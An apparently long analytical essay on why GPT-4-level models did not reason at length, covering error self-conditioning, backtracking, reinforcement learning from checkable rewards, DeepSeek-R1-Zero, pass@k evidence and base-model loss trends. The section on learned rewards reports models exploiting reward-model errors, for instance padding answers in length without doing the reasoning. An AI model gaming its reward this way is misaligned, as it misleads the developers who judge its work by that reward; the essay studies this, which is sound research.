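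Nearly all the tested models got the first turn right almost every time. But for Qwen3-32B, the best of the openly available models in this experiment, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even though it never had to decide what to do next. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would have produced that result, but the model started well above 95%, so its accuracy must have fallen during the run. Models stayed nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them. They made more errors when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

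Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline. With each turn, the model's context gets longer, and it also contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. When the history had no errors, larger models did better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When the history had more errors, accuracy fell, even in larger models.

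When a model's earlier mistakes are in its context, it becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect called self-conditioning. This makes sense because pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a list full of mistakes is another mistake.

Asking models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, although this was hard to test because the experimenters had to write artificial reasoning for the earlier turns. Asking models to check their work had mixed results because the checks used up the available space and some contained new errors. But the Qwen3 models trained to reason were just as accurate on the hundredth turn when every earlier answer was wrong.

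The training may not be the only reason for this. Reinforcement learning rewards success on the task rather than a likely continuation, which could have broken the habit. But the setup also removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have been less exposed to it. Models without reasoning training also did better when the experimenters hid most of the history. Hiding the history works when only the latest total matters, but it wouldn't help with a proof that depends on an early result.

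Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many actions. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. One agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are subjective, and because the experiments used newer models, the results are only indirect evidence about GPT-4.

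The same study shows that small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase how many steps a model can complete. In another experiment, models had to add many numbers within a single answer. Without writing out any reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than a few, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If accuracy per number was constant, it was about 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 99.99% for GPT-5. The two models would look identical on a test with one step per question, even though GPT-5 could add about five times as many numbers.

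Slow progress on short tests, or small reductions in a base model's loss, can therefore hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete. We can't convert these measures directly into task length, since a token is not a reasoning step. But the possibility of such gains is a reason not to infer a plateau in value from a flattening curve alone.

### Text that leaves out the search

People rarely write down everything they try when they solve a problem. A textbook proof usually omits the approaches that failed, and a published program does not show the earlier versions that crashed. Writers also leave out many steps because their readers can fill them in. A commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), a LessWrong post about o1-preview, thought that these omissions were why prompting alone had not produced careful reasoning. The examples of good answers that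 contractors wrote for OpenAI's models probably omitted steps too, since contractors write down the answer they want the customer to see.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that learning from finished solutions can leave a model unable to search efficiently, at least in a simple mathematical setting. The paper represents reasoning as finding a path through a graph. The path starts at a fork with W branches, one of which leads to the target. Each branch contains K pairs of points, and L parallel edges connect the two points in each pair. The model chooses its next edge based only on the last edge it took.

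Pretraining teaches the model which edges connect but gives it no preference among them. Wei and Kim then compare two kinds of further training. The first uses only shortest paths to the target, much like a set of worked solutions. The model learns to keep going forward, but these paths never show a return from a dead end. When it comes back from the wrong end of a branch, it still chooses at random. With L equal to 5, only one of the six edges at the inner point of each pair leads back towards the fork. The other five lead forward, and once the model takes one of them, it continues to the same dead end again.

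For the model that learned from shortest paths, search time grows in proportion to W × L^K. In the second kind of training, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and gets a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for the length of the path. It runs into dead ends during training and learns to go straight back to the fork, so its search time grows only in proportion to W × K. In an experiment with W and K equal to 15 and L equal to 5, the reinforcement-learning model needed about 900 steps on average. With the same values, the factor L^K in the first model's search time is about 30 billion.

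Imitation can teach backtracking if the examples contain it. Wei and Kim show that a new model trained on the successful model's full paths, including the wrong turns, searches just as efficiently. A program that stops the model from using the same edge twice also removes the exponential growth, though the search remains slower by a factor of about L. Reinforcement learning has an advantage in this setting mainly because it exposes the model to failed attempts.

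The proof concerns a model with almost no memory, and real training text includes some failed attempts, such as programmers' discussions of bugs. GPT-4's training data presumably included examples of people changing their minds. So we can't conclude that its training made backtracking impossible, but it is plausible that the examples were too rare for it to backtrack regularly.

More search in the training data doesn't always help, either. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on two puzzles, some on complete records of a systematic search and others only on correct solutions. At test time, the second group made several separate attempts, using the same total computation as the first, and succeeded if any attempt was correct. Training on the full search worked better for Sudoku but worse for CountDown, a game in which the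 player combines four numbers to reach a target.

In CountDown, models trained on search records copied the inefficient search in them, while models trained on solutions found better strategies. Leaving one step out of each search record improved the results, apparently because the models could do that step without writing it down. But Qin and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning consistently improved the models that could backtrack and had mixed results for the others. Their models had at most 38 million parameters and a perfect way to recognise a correct answer, so the results may differ for large models on harder problems.

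### The limits of a learned reward

OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning on its models before o1, but problems with the reward kept them from learning to search. In RLHF, a model that trains for too long can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used these to train a language model. By the large reward model's scores, the language model's answers improved at first and then got worse, even as the smaller reward models kept giving them higher scores.

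The result followed this formula:

R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the improvement measured by the large reward model, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The distance d measures how far the language model has moved from where it started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

R is highest at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), a value about 2.7 times as large. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the formula holds that far, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose all its gains.

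In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the best achievable result, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more preference data did help.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that train directly on human preferences. Smaller models, and models kept close to their starting point, also relied more on simple features such as answer length. This is a particular danger for reasoning, because a model could learn to write more without working anything out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiments by Gao and colleagues as the closest precedent for its work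 on how much models can gain from this sort of training.

Developers therefore probably had to keep RLHF short or keep the trained model close to the original. These studies don't describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4, however, and Nesov presented his remark about early stopping as something he had gathered rather than observed. Long reasoning probably required a larger change in behaviour than a learned reward could safely guide. The reward model also scored complete answers to ordinary requests, so it was unlikely to favour an answer in which the model found an error on the second page and started again. An automatic check of the final answer doesn't depend on how tidy the writing is, and it is much harder to fool than a reward model on a mathematics problem.

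### The base model or its training?

Nesov thought GPT-4-level models failed at long reasoning because reading comprehension had only just started to work at that scale, and because RLHF was too brittle to build up reasoning ability the base model lacked. He expected a larger base model to help with both.

There is good evidence for the second reason. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model for each. Both reached their best results at almost the same distance from their starting models, so the larger one was no less vulnerable to over-optimisation. Enlarging only the model that writes the answers would therefore probably not have been enough. A larger base model might have made RLHF less brittle, however, if developers had also used it to build a better reward model.

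Reading comprehension seems less important. The models in the running-total experiment understood their instructions and still failed within a few turns. GPT-4 could read its own solutions well enough to solve nearly all school mathematics problems, but it lacked a reliable way to tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Poor understanding may have contributed to its failure on the disguised planning problems. Comprehension may also have been a precondition, since a model can't usefully check a long argument that it doesn't understand.

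*Perplexity and Intelligence* appears to contradict Nesov. In it, OpenAI recalls that GPT-4 was already "proficient at utilizing chain-of-thought reasoning productively", which led the company to train specifically for this ability and create reasoning models. Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 40%. This modest improvement in prediction seems to have accompanied a valuable new ability.

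OpenAI and Nesov can both be right if they had different lengths of reasoning in mind. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt. If such a problem takes about five steps, its accuracy was about 99% per step. At that rate it would have an even chance of completing 75 steps correctly and about a 1% chance of completing 500. OpenAI could reasonably call this productive reasoning even if very long traces were useless, as Nesov said. OpenAI gave no trace lengths or test results, and it was looking back on a decision that had turned out well, so its remark doesn't settle how close GPT-4 was to reasoning at length.

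The best way to tell whether GPT-4-level models failed because of a weak base model or missing training is to change one and keep the other the same. OpenAI came close to doing this with o1, which Valmeekam and colleagues thought was most likely built on a modified GPT-4o. GPT-4o had solved none of the 600 disguised planning problems without a worked example. After reasoning training, and with far more computation per problem, o1-preview solved 317. If o1 was built that way, the base model could support much longer reasoning than anyone had got from it, and most of what it lacked was training. DeepSeek's later success with R1 supports the same conclusion.

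The size of the base model still matters. In the running-total experiment, larger models from the same family made fewer mistakes and kept going longer, with or without written reasoning. Reasoning training can teach a model to recover from mistakes, but making fewer of them still helps. The same training might also have achieved little with a model much weaker than GPT-4.

Nesov expected a larger base model to reason at length with only light further training. This was still untested when o1 appeared, because nobody had released a base model well beyond GPT-4's scale. In the discussion of *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, one commenter suggested that o1 was no smarter than its base model and only better at "packaging its intelligence" into long traces, because training that moves a model too far from its starting point makes it worse. That argument relies on the results for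 learned rewards. When a program can check the answer, the reward may stay accurate much further from the starting point, so training could add new abilities as well as draw out existing ones.

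## Whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning or draws it out

Nesov left open whether o1's training only drew out reasoning that the base model could already do occasionally, or added abilities that the base model lacked. In the first case, base models would remain the bottleneck. In the second, reinforcement learning would be a separate dimension of scaling, and developers could keep improving models this way for as long as they could check the results, even if pretraining had stalled.

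OpenAI published too little about o1 to settle this. Most of the evidence comes from open models, starting with the one that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released in January 2025.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without examples of reasoning to imitate. The prompt contained an instruction to write out the reasoning and then the answer, but no guidance on how to reason.

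The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then scored each answer on two equally weighted checks: whether it was correct and whether it followed the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared each answer with the others in its group:

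A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative advantage. The table shows the advantages when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, ignoring the format check.

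| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. But if the model attempts a question 16 times and every answer is wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. This kind of training therefore has to start from successes that the model already produces by chance. Practice on easier problems can raise the model's chances on harder ones until those also produce an occasional success, so the need for early successes is a weaker argument for elicitation than it may seem.

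DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its reasoning traces grew steadily to thousands of tokens. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common, and "wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, so part of the late improvement came from allowing longer answers.

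Developers using RLHF had to keep the model close to its starting point, but DeepSeek let R1-Zero move a long way. It applied only a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, and every 400 steps it updated that reference to the latest version of R1-Zero. When it later trained R1, the finished product, it used learned rewards for helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With more training on these rewards, the reward could keep rising while performance on programming problems fell.

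The starting score of 15.6% makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%, though this baseline is also imperfect because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an early reasoning model. The improvement seems to extend beyond familiar problems, because R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, an exam published after its training.

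DeepSeek had first tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models became repetitive and could not use the extra length to reason better. The approach worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning depends heavily on the capacity of the base model, which supports Nesov's first possibility, at least for small models.

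### Evidence for elicitation

Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, got existing models to reason at length without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning them on at most about a thousand worked examples. That few examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have come from earlier training. But the examples contained long reasoning traces, so the models did not discover how to reason this way themselves.

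A weaker model may need many more examples. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on long traces from a larger reasoning model. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, passed 70% and was still rising after 3.5 billion tokens of traces. When the model was fine-tuned on short solutions instead, its accuracy levelled off below 55%.

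Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RLVR only draws out existing ability. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

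In one training run, the model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% when it had one attempt at each, but fell steadily when it had 256. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers probabilities as high as those of its own more typical answers. Two problems are a very small sample, but this result is consistent with the others.

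### What pass@k can and cannot show

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. Training raises the rate on the first to 60% but lowers it on the second to 0.1%, perhaps because the model has stopped trying an unusual approach.

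| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 16 | 28% | 51% |
| 256 | 99% | 61% |

The trained model is far more useful when given one attempt, but the base model solves more problems when given 256. Yue and colleagues found curves much like this. They are good evidence that training made some correct solutions rarer, and that the base models could already reach most of the solutions the trained models used.

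Luck seems to explain only a small part of the base models' success. Some correct AIME answers could have been lucky, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six AIME problems they could judge and for 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard.

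A more serious limitation is that a high pass@256 may be of little practical use, because someone still has to find the right answer among 256 attempts. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about four points.

Reliability also matters much more in longer tasks, because errors compound. A model that gets each of ten parts right 10% of the time will almost certainly solve any one part within 100 attempts, but it will complete all ten in a single run only about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90% per part, the model completes the whole task about 35% of the time. Training that only draws out existing ability on short problems can therefore produce what amounts to a new ability on long ones. Most pass@k studies use short problems, so they are likely to miss this effect.

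Failure at large k doesn't prove that a solution is out of the model's reach either. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%.

### Changing a few of the base model's choices

If the base model already contains the solutions, it may be possible to get them out without further training. Karan and Du tried this in 2025 with a method called power sampling, which favours answers to which the base model already gives a high probability. With a power of 4, an answer twice as probable as another is chosen 16 times as often. They reported results on MATH-500 close to those of reinforcement learning.

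*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from power sampling. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, power sampling was no better overall than taking the most probable token at each step. Long answers also ended in repetition about twice as often. The tests limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling might do better with a higher limit.

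At each step, they then compared the base model's most probable token with the trained model's. The base model wrote as usual except where the two tokens differed, and there they substituted the trained model's token. This happened for about 4% of tokens. The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems with one attempt each.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
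| Base model | 10.0% | |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model with 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the rest depended on later choices. When the base model used its own most probable token at the points of disagreement, it reached only 14.7%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit either.

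The base model wrote 96% of the tokens and could clearly carry out most of the reasoning once it had the right direction. This supports the view that reinforcement learning draws out reasoning the model already has. But a single token from the trained model can redirect everything that follows, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The trained model had learned when to change direction, and the base model's existing preferences were a poor substitute for that skill. Whether the skill counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but it is useful, and power sampling could not recover it.

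*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 published models with the models they started from. It divides the gain differently, into finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing within the limit. When the starting models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up on closer inspection.

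This is strong evidence about a second round of reasoning training but weaker evidence about the first, because all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly by imitating traces from larger models. The models may have gained the new abilities then. Yang is also an independent researcher working alone, and other groups have yet to check the results.

### Evidence for added ability

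ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, reported that much longer reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. That is a plausible answer to Yue and colleagues, who left open whether more training would change their result. But Yang's comparison included a successor, ProRL v2, whose entire gain on physics problems with an 8,000-token limit came from finishing within that limit. ProRL v2 may still have gained new abilities on other kinds of task.

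The clearest 2026 result comes from an artificial setting in which researchers could control each problem's difficulty and inspect every step. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested a base model on 80 problems at five levels of difficulty. At the two hardest levels, the model solved none of the problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The base model might still have succeeded after many thousands of attempts, but for practical purposes the training enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

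*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a similar difference on a more practical task, writing formal specifications that state exactly what a program should do. Within 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the reverse was true of only one. The gap was still shrinking, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had little room left to improve. The starting model might eventually have caught up, but there was no sign that training had reduced the range of problems the model could solve, as it had in the work of Yue and colleagues.

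Two other results from 2026 are weaker evidence because they gave the original model only 16 attempts at each problem. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps, and its best of two attempts beat the original model's best of 16. In *PRISM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gradually learned to solve programming problems that it had failed 16 times before training. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so the model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally. The problems also came from the training set, so the result doesn't show that the new ability carried over to other problems.

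The disagreement may be largely due to differences between tasks. Base models were trained on a lot of competition mathematics, so they are seldom completely unable to produce a correct solution. They were probably trained on much less text about unusual puzzles, formal specifications or long searches. Reinforcement learning can teach them more on these tasks, as long as the model occasionally succeeds or can work up from easier problems.

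Training can fail entirely when neither condition holds. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Sudoku, which their main model could not solve at all. An answer earned 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for the right solution. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed at 0.1, so the model learned only the format. When the researchers first trained it on solutions that each contained five wrong turns and recoveries, then applied reinforcement learning, it solved 28.9% of the puzzles. With solutions that contained no wrong turns, it solved 14.4%.

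The evidence therefore partly supports both of Nesov's possibilities. On familiar short problems, most of the measured gain from reinforcement learning has come from making existing abilities reliable. It can do more than this on some tasks, but the base model affects where training can start and how quickly it progresses. A developer whose base models had stopped improving could still make progress through reinforcement learning, though probably not indefinitely.

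### Why base models respond differently

Gandhi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the same reinforcement learning greatly improved a Qwen base model but only slightly helped a Llama base model of similar size. One proposed explanation, according to Cai and colleagues, is that Qwen already used words such as "wait" and "verify" in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning can reward a model when checking its work helps, but there is little to reward if the model almost never checks.

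Yeo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate long traces and then applied reinforcement learning to both. Each model's answers grew until they exceeded the length limit, and accuracy fell. Llama's answer lengths fluctuated more, which is another difference between the two families. A reward that took length into account made Llama's training more stable, so the training method was part of the problem.

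Better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned to reflect. When Yeo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the words they used as signs of reflection did not become noticeably more common, and its answers never grew longer than the base model's. They suspected the model was too small or had seen too many short solutions. Starting with long traces from a stronger model and then applying reinforcement learning gave an accuracy of 85.9%.

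A model's habit of checking its work and starting again may come from ordinary web text. Yeo and colleagues searched a large collection of mathematical pages for phrases typical of long reasoning. They found many in forum threads, where people proposed different approaches and corrected each other. They suggested that reinforcement learning mainly recombines skills a model picked up from such text. This is plausible, but a search for similar phrases can't establish where a model learned its habits.

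If the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from training data, developers should be able to remove much of that difference. OctoThinker, another 2025 project, trained Llama models further on good mathematical text and found that they then responded much better to reinforcement learning. The results of Cai and colleagues are consistent with this. After training on examples with backtracking, the best 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 26.9% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 28.9% for the best Qwen model of that size. On the number puzzle Countdown, Llama's best score was 63.0% and Qwen's was 69.7%.

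Size still matters when a model has to discover its own methods. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% by imitating R1's answers, without reinforcement learning, so it evidently had the capacity to reason much better than trial and error had taught it to. Nesov had expected that cheaper models could learn to reason from the traces of larger ones. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model increased the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts, which RLVR did not.

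### A GPT-4-level base model of 2023

R1-Zero suggests that GPT-4's base model could also have learned to reason at length, but only if it was similar enough to R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3e24 FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

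DeepSeek-V3-Base was probably at about GPT-4's level of general ability or somewhat above, even though it was trained with less compute. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years before DeepSeek trained V3-Base. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as Epoch AI estimated, V3-Base's 3.3e24 FLOP achieved about as much as 3e25 FLOP would have in 2022. V3-Base can also store more information than its compute suggests, because it leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token. It scored 87.1% on MMLU, close to the 88.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o.

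Its training text is a bigger problem for the comparison. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says the mathematical and programming text exposed the model to a large amount of reasoning, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Much less text like this was available for GPT-4 in 2022, because the web contained hardly any reasoning written by models. More recent base models are even less informative about GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues cite work that traces the opening "Alright" to text in Qwen3's training data, so reinforcement learning may have drawn out reasoning that was already in that data.

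DeepSeek tested whether a model could learn better reasoning without having seen traces from o1 or its successors. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. So a model could improve without those traces. But this was a specialised mathematics model, its final scores were still low, and its training text could have included step-by-step solutions from earlier models.

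GPT-4 had clear advantages over the small models that failed. It was almost certainly well above the size at which DeepSeek's method began to work, and it solved enough multi-step problems for a program to find successes to reward. Given the text available at the time, it might have responded more like Llama than Qwen. In that case, OpenAI could have started with a modest number of examples showing wrong turns and corrections, which people could have written in 2023. I think GPT-4's base model could probably have learned to reason usefully over thousands of tokens, though perhaps not as well as R1-Zero, but nobody has published the experiment that would settle this.

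A lack of chips probably wasn't the obstacle. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. OpenAI used roughly 24,000 A100s for GPT-4. At a third of the speed per chip, they could have done the same amount of computation in about 13 hours. GPT-4 would have needed more computation than DeepSeek's model, but even twenty times as much would have taken only about 11 days. OpenAI would also have needed experiments to find a method that worked, and these could easily have taken longer than the final run.

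## Whether base models after GPT-4 fell below the trend

Reinforcement learning starts from what a base model can already do, so it matters whether base models kept improving after GPT-4. Two OpenAI releases give outsiders good evidence on this. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training. In November 2026, it published measurements of how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict the same body of code.

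### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute, which made it half a step by OpenAI's convention. In a talk that Lockwood quotes, members of the training team explained that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase. Timothy B. Lee (2025), however, presented GPT-4.5 as the next generation in all but name in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*. Altman warned at the release that the model would not "crush benchmarks".

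OpenAI's announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
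| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six tests, with the largest gains in mathematics and in recalling facts. But o3-mini was well ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics, science and one of the two programming tests. It did worst on obscure facts, which fits Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl's prediction that longer reasoning would not make up for missing knowledge.

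OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which were 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices in early 2025. Yet OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57% of the time on everyday questions and 63% on professional ones. In April 2025, OpenAI announced it would stop offering the model to developers in July, because the new GPT-4.1 did about as well or better on many tasks for much less money. Developers had access to GPT-4.5 for four and a half months, though some ChatGPT subscribers kept it longer.

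Ord takes this history as a sign that the extra compute achieved little. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, researchers needed new benchmarks to measure what it could do. He saw nothing like that with GPT-4.5, whose gains in his view covered about half the range of one benchmark. Others reply that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the earliest tests gave GPT-4 little help in finding the right files. With a better program for searching and editing code, a later version of GPT-4 already solved about 22% of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

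The table has the opposite bias, since it compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o rather than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used only about five times as much compute as GPT-4o, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also spent months improving GPT-4o's post-training, and Ord asks whether it did the same for GPT-4.5. If it did, the larger base model added little. If it didn't, he suspects that OpenAI neglected its most expensive model because the company did not think much of it. For the same reason, he wonders why OpenAI didn't turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model.

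Hardware is a fairly good answer to that, because reinforcement learning is slow if the model doesn't fit in the fast memory of a few linked chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts that memory at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes for Nvidia's older eight-chip servers, compared with 8 terabytes for Google's Trillium systems and 6 for Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep a smaller flagship until it had enough of Nvidia's newer racks, in mid to late 2026. Ord replies that if large models are too slow or expensive to train for reasoning, that is a serious drawback of scaling. He is right, but newer chips can reduce the drawback.

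The lack of reasoning training may also have hidden much of the base model's value. The essay by tmychow cites open-source experiments in which reinforcement learning worked much better on models with more pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 was probably a reasonable half-step in ability but a poor product at its price. Benchmark scores can't establish much more, because nobody had published a forecast of how ten times GPT-4's compute should change them.

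### The loss of OpenAI's base models

Scaling laws predict loss, and OpenAI's researchers preferred to judge GPT-4.5 by its loss. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, they think of pretraining as compression and expect small reductions in loss to bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour. They measured the loss on the company's own code, which they knew was not on the internet.

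On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its results for base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same text with OpenAI's permission. The last column below converts each loss into the model's typical probability for the correct token.

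| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 47% |
| An unreleased OpenAI model | about 0.73 | 48% |

The chart shows the long flat stretch that Mowshowitz noticed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The loss then fell by about 0.15 in roughly a year, nearly twice the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. At the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already described the previous two years as "surprisingly slow", according to the newsletter Natural 20 (2026).

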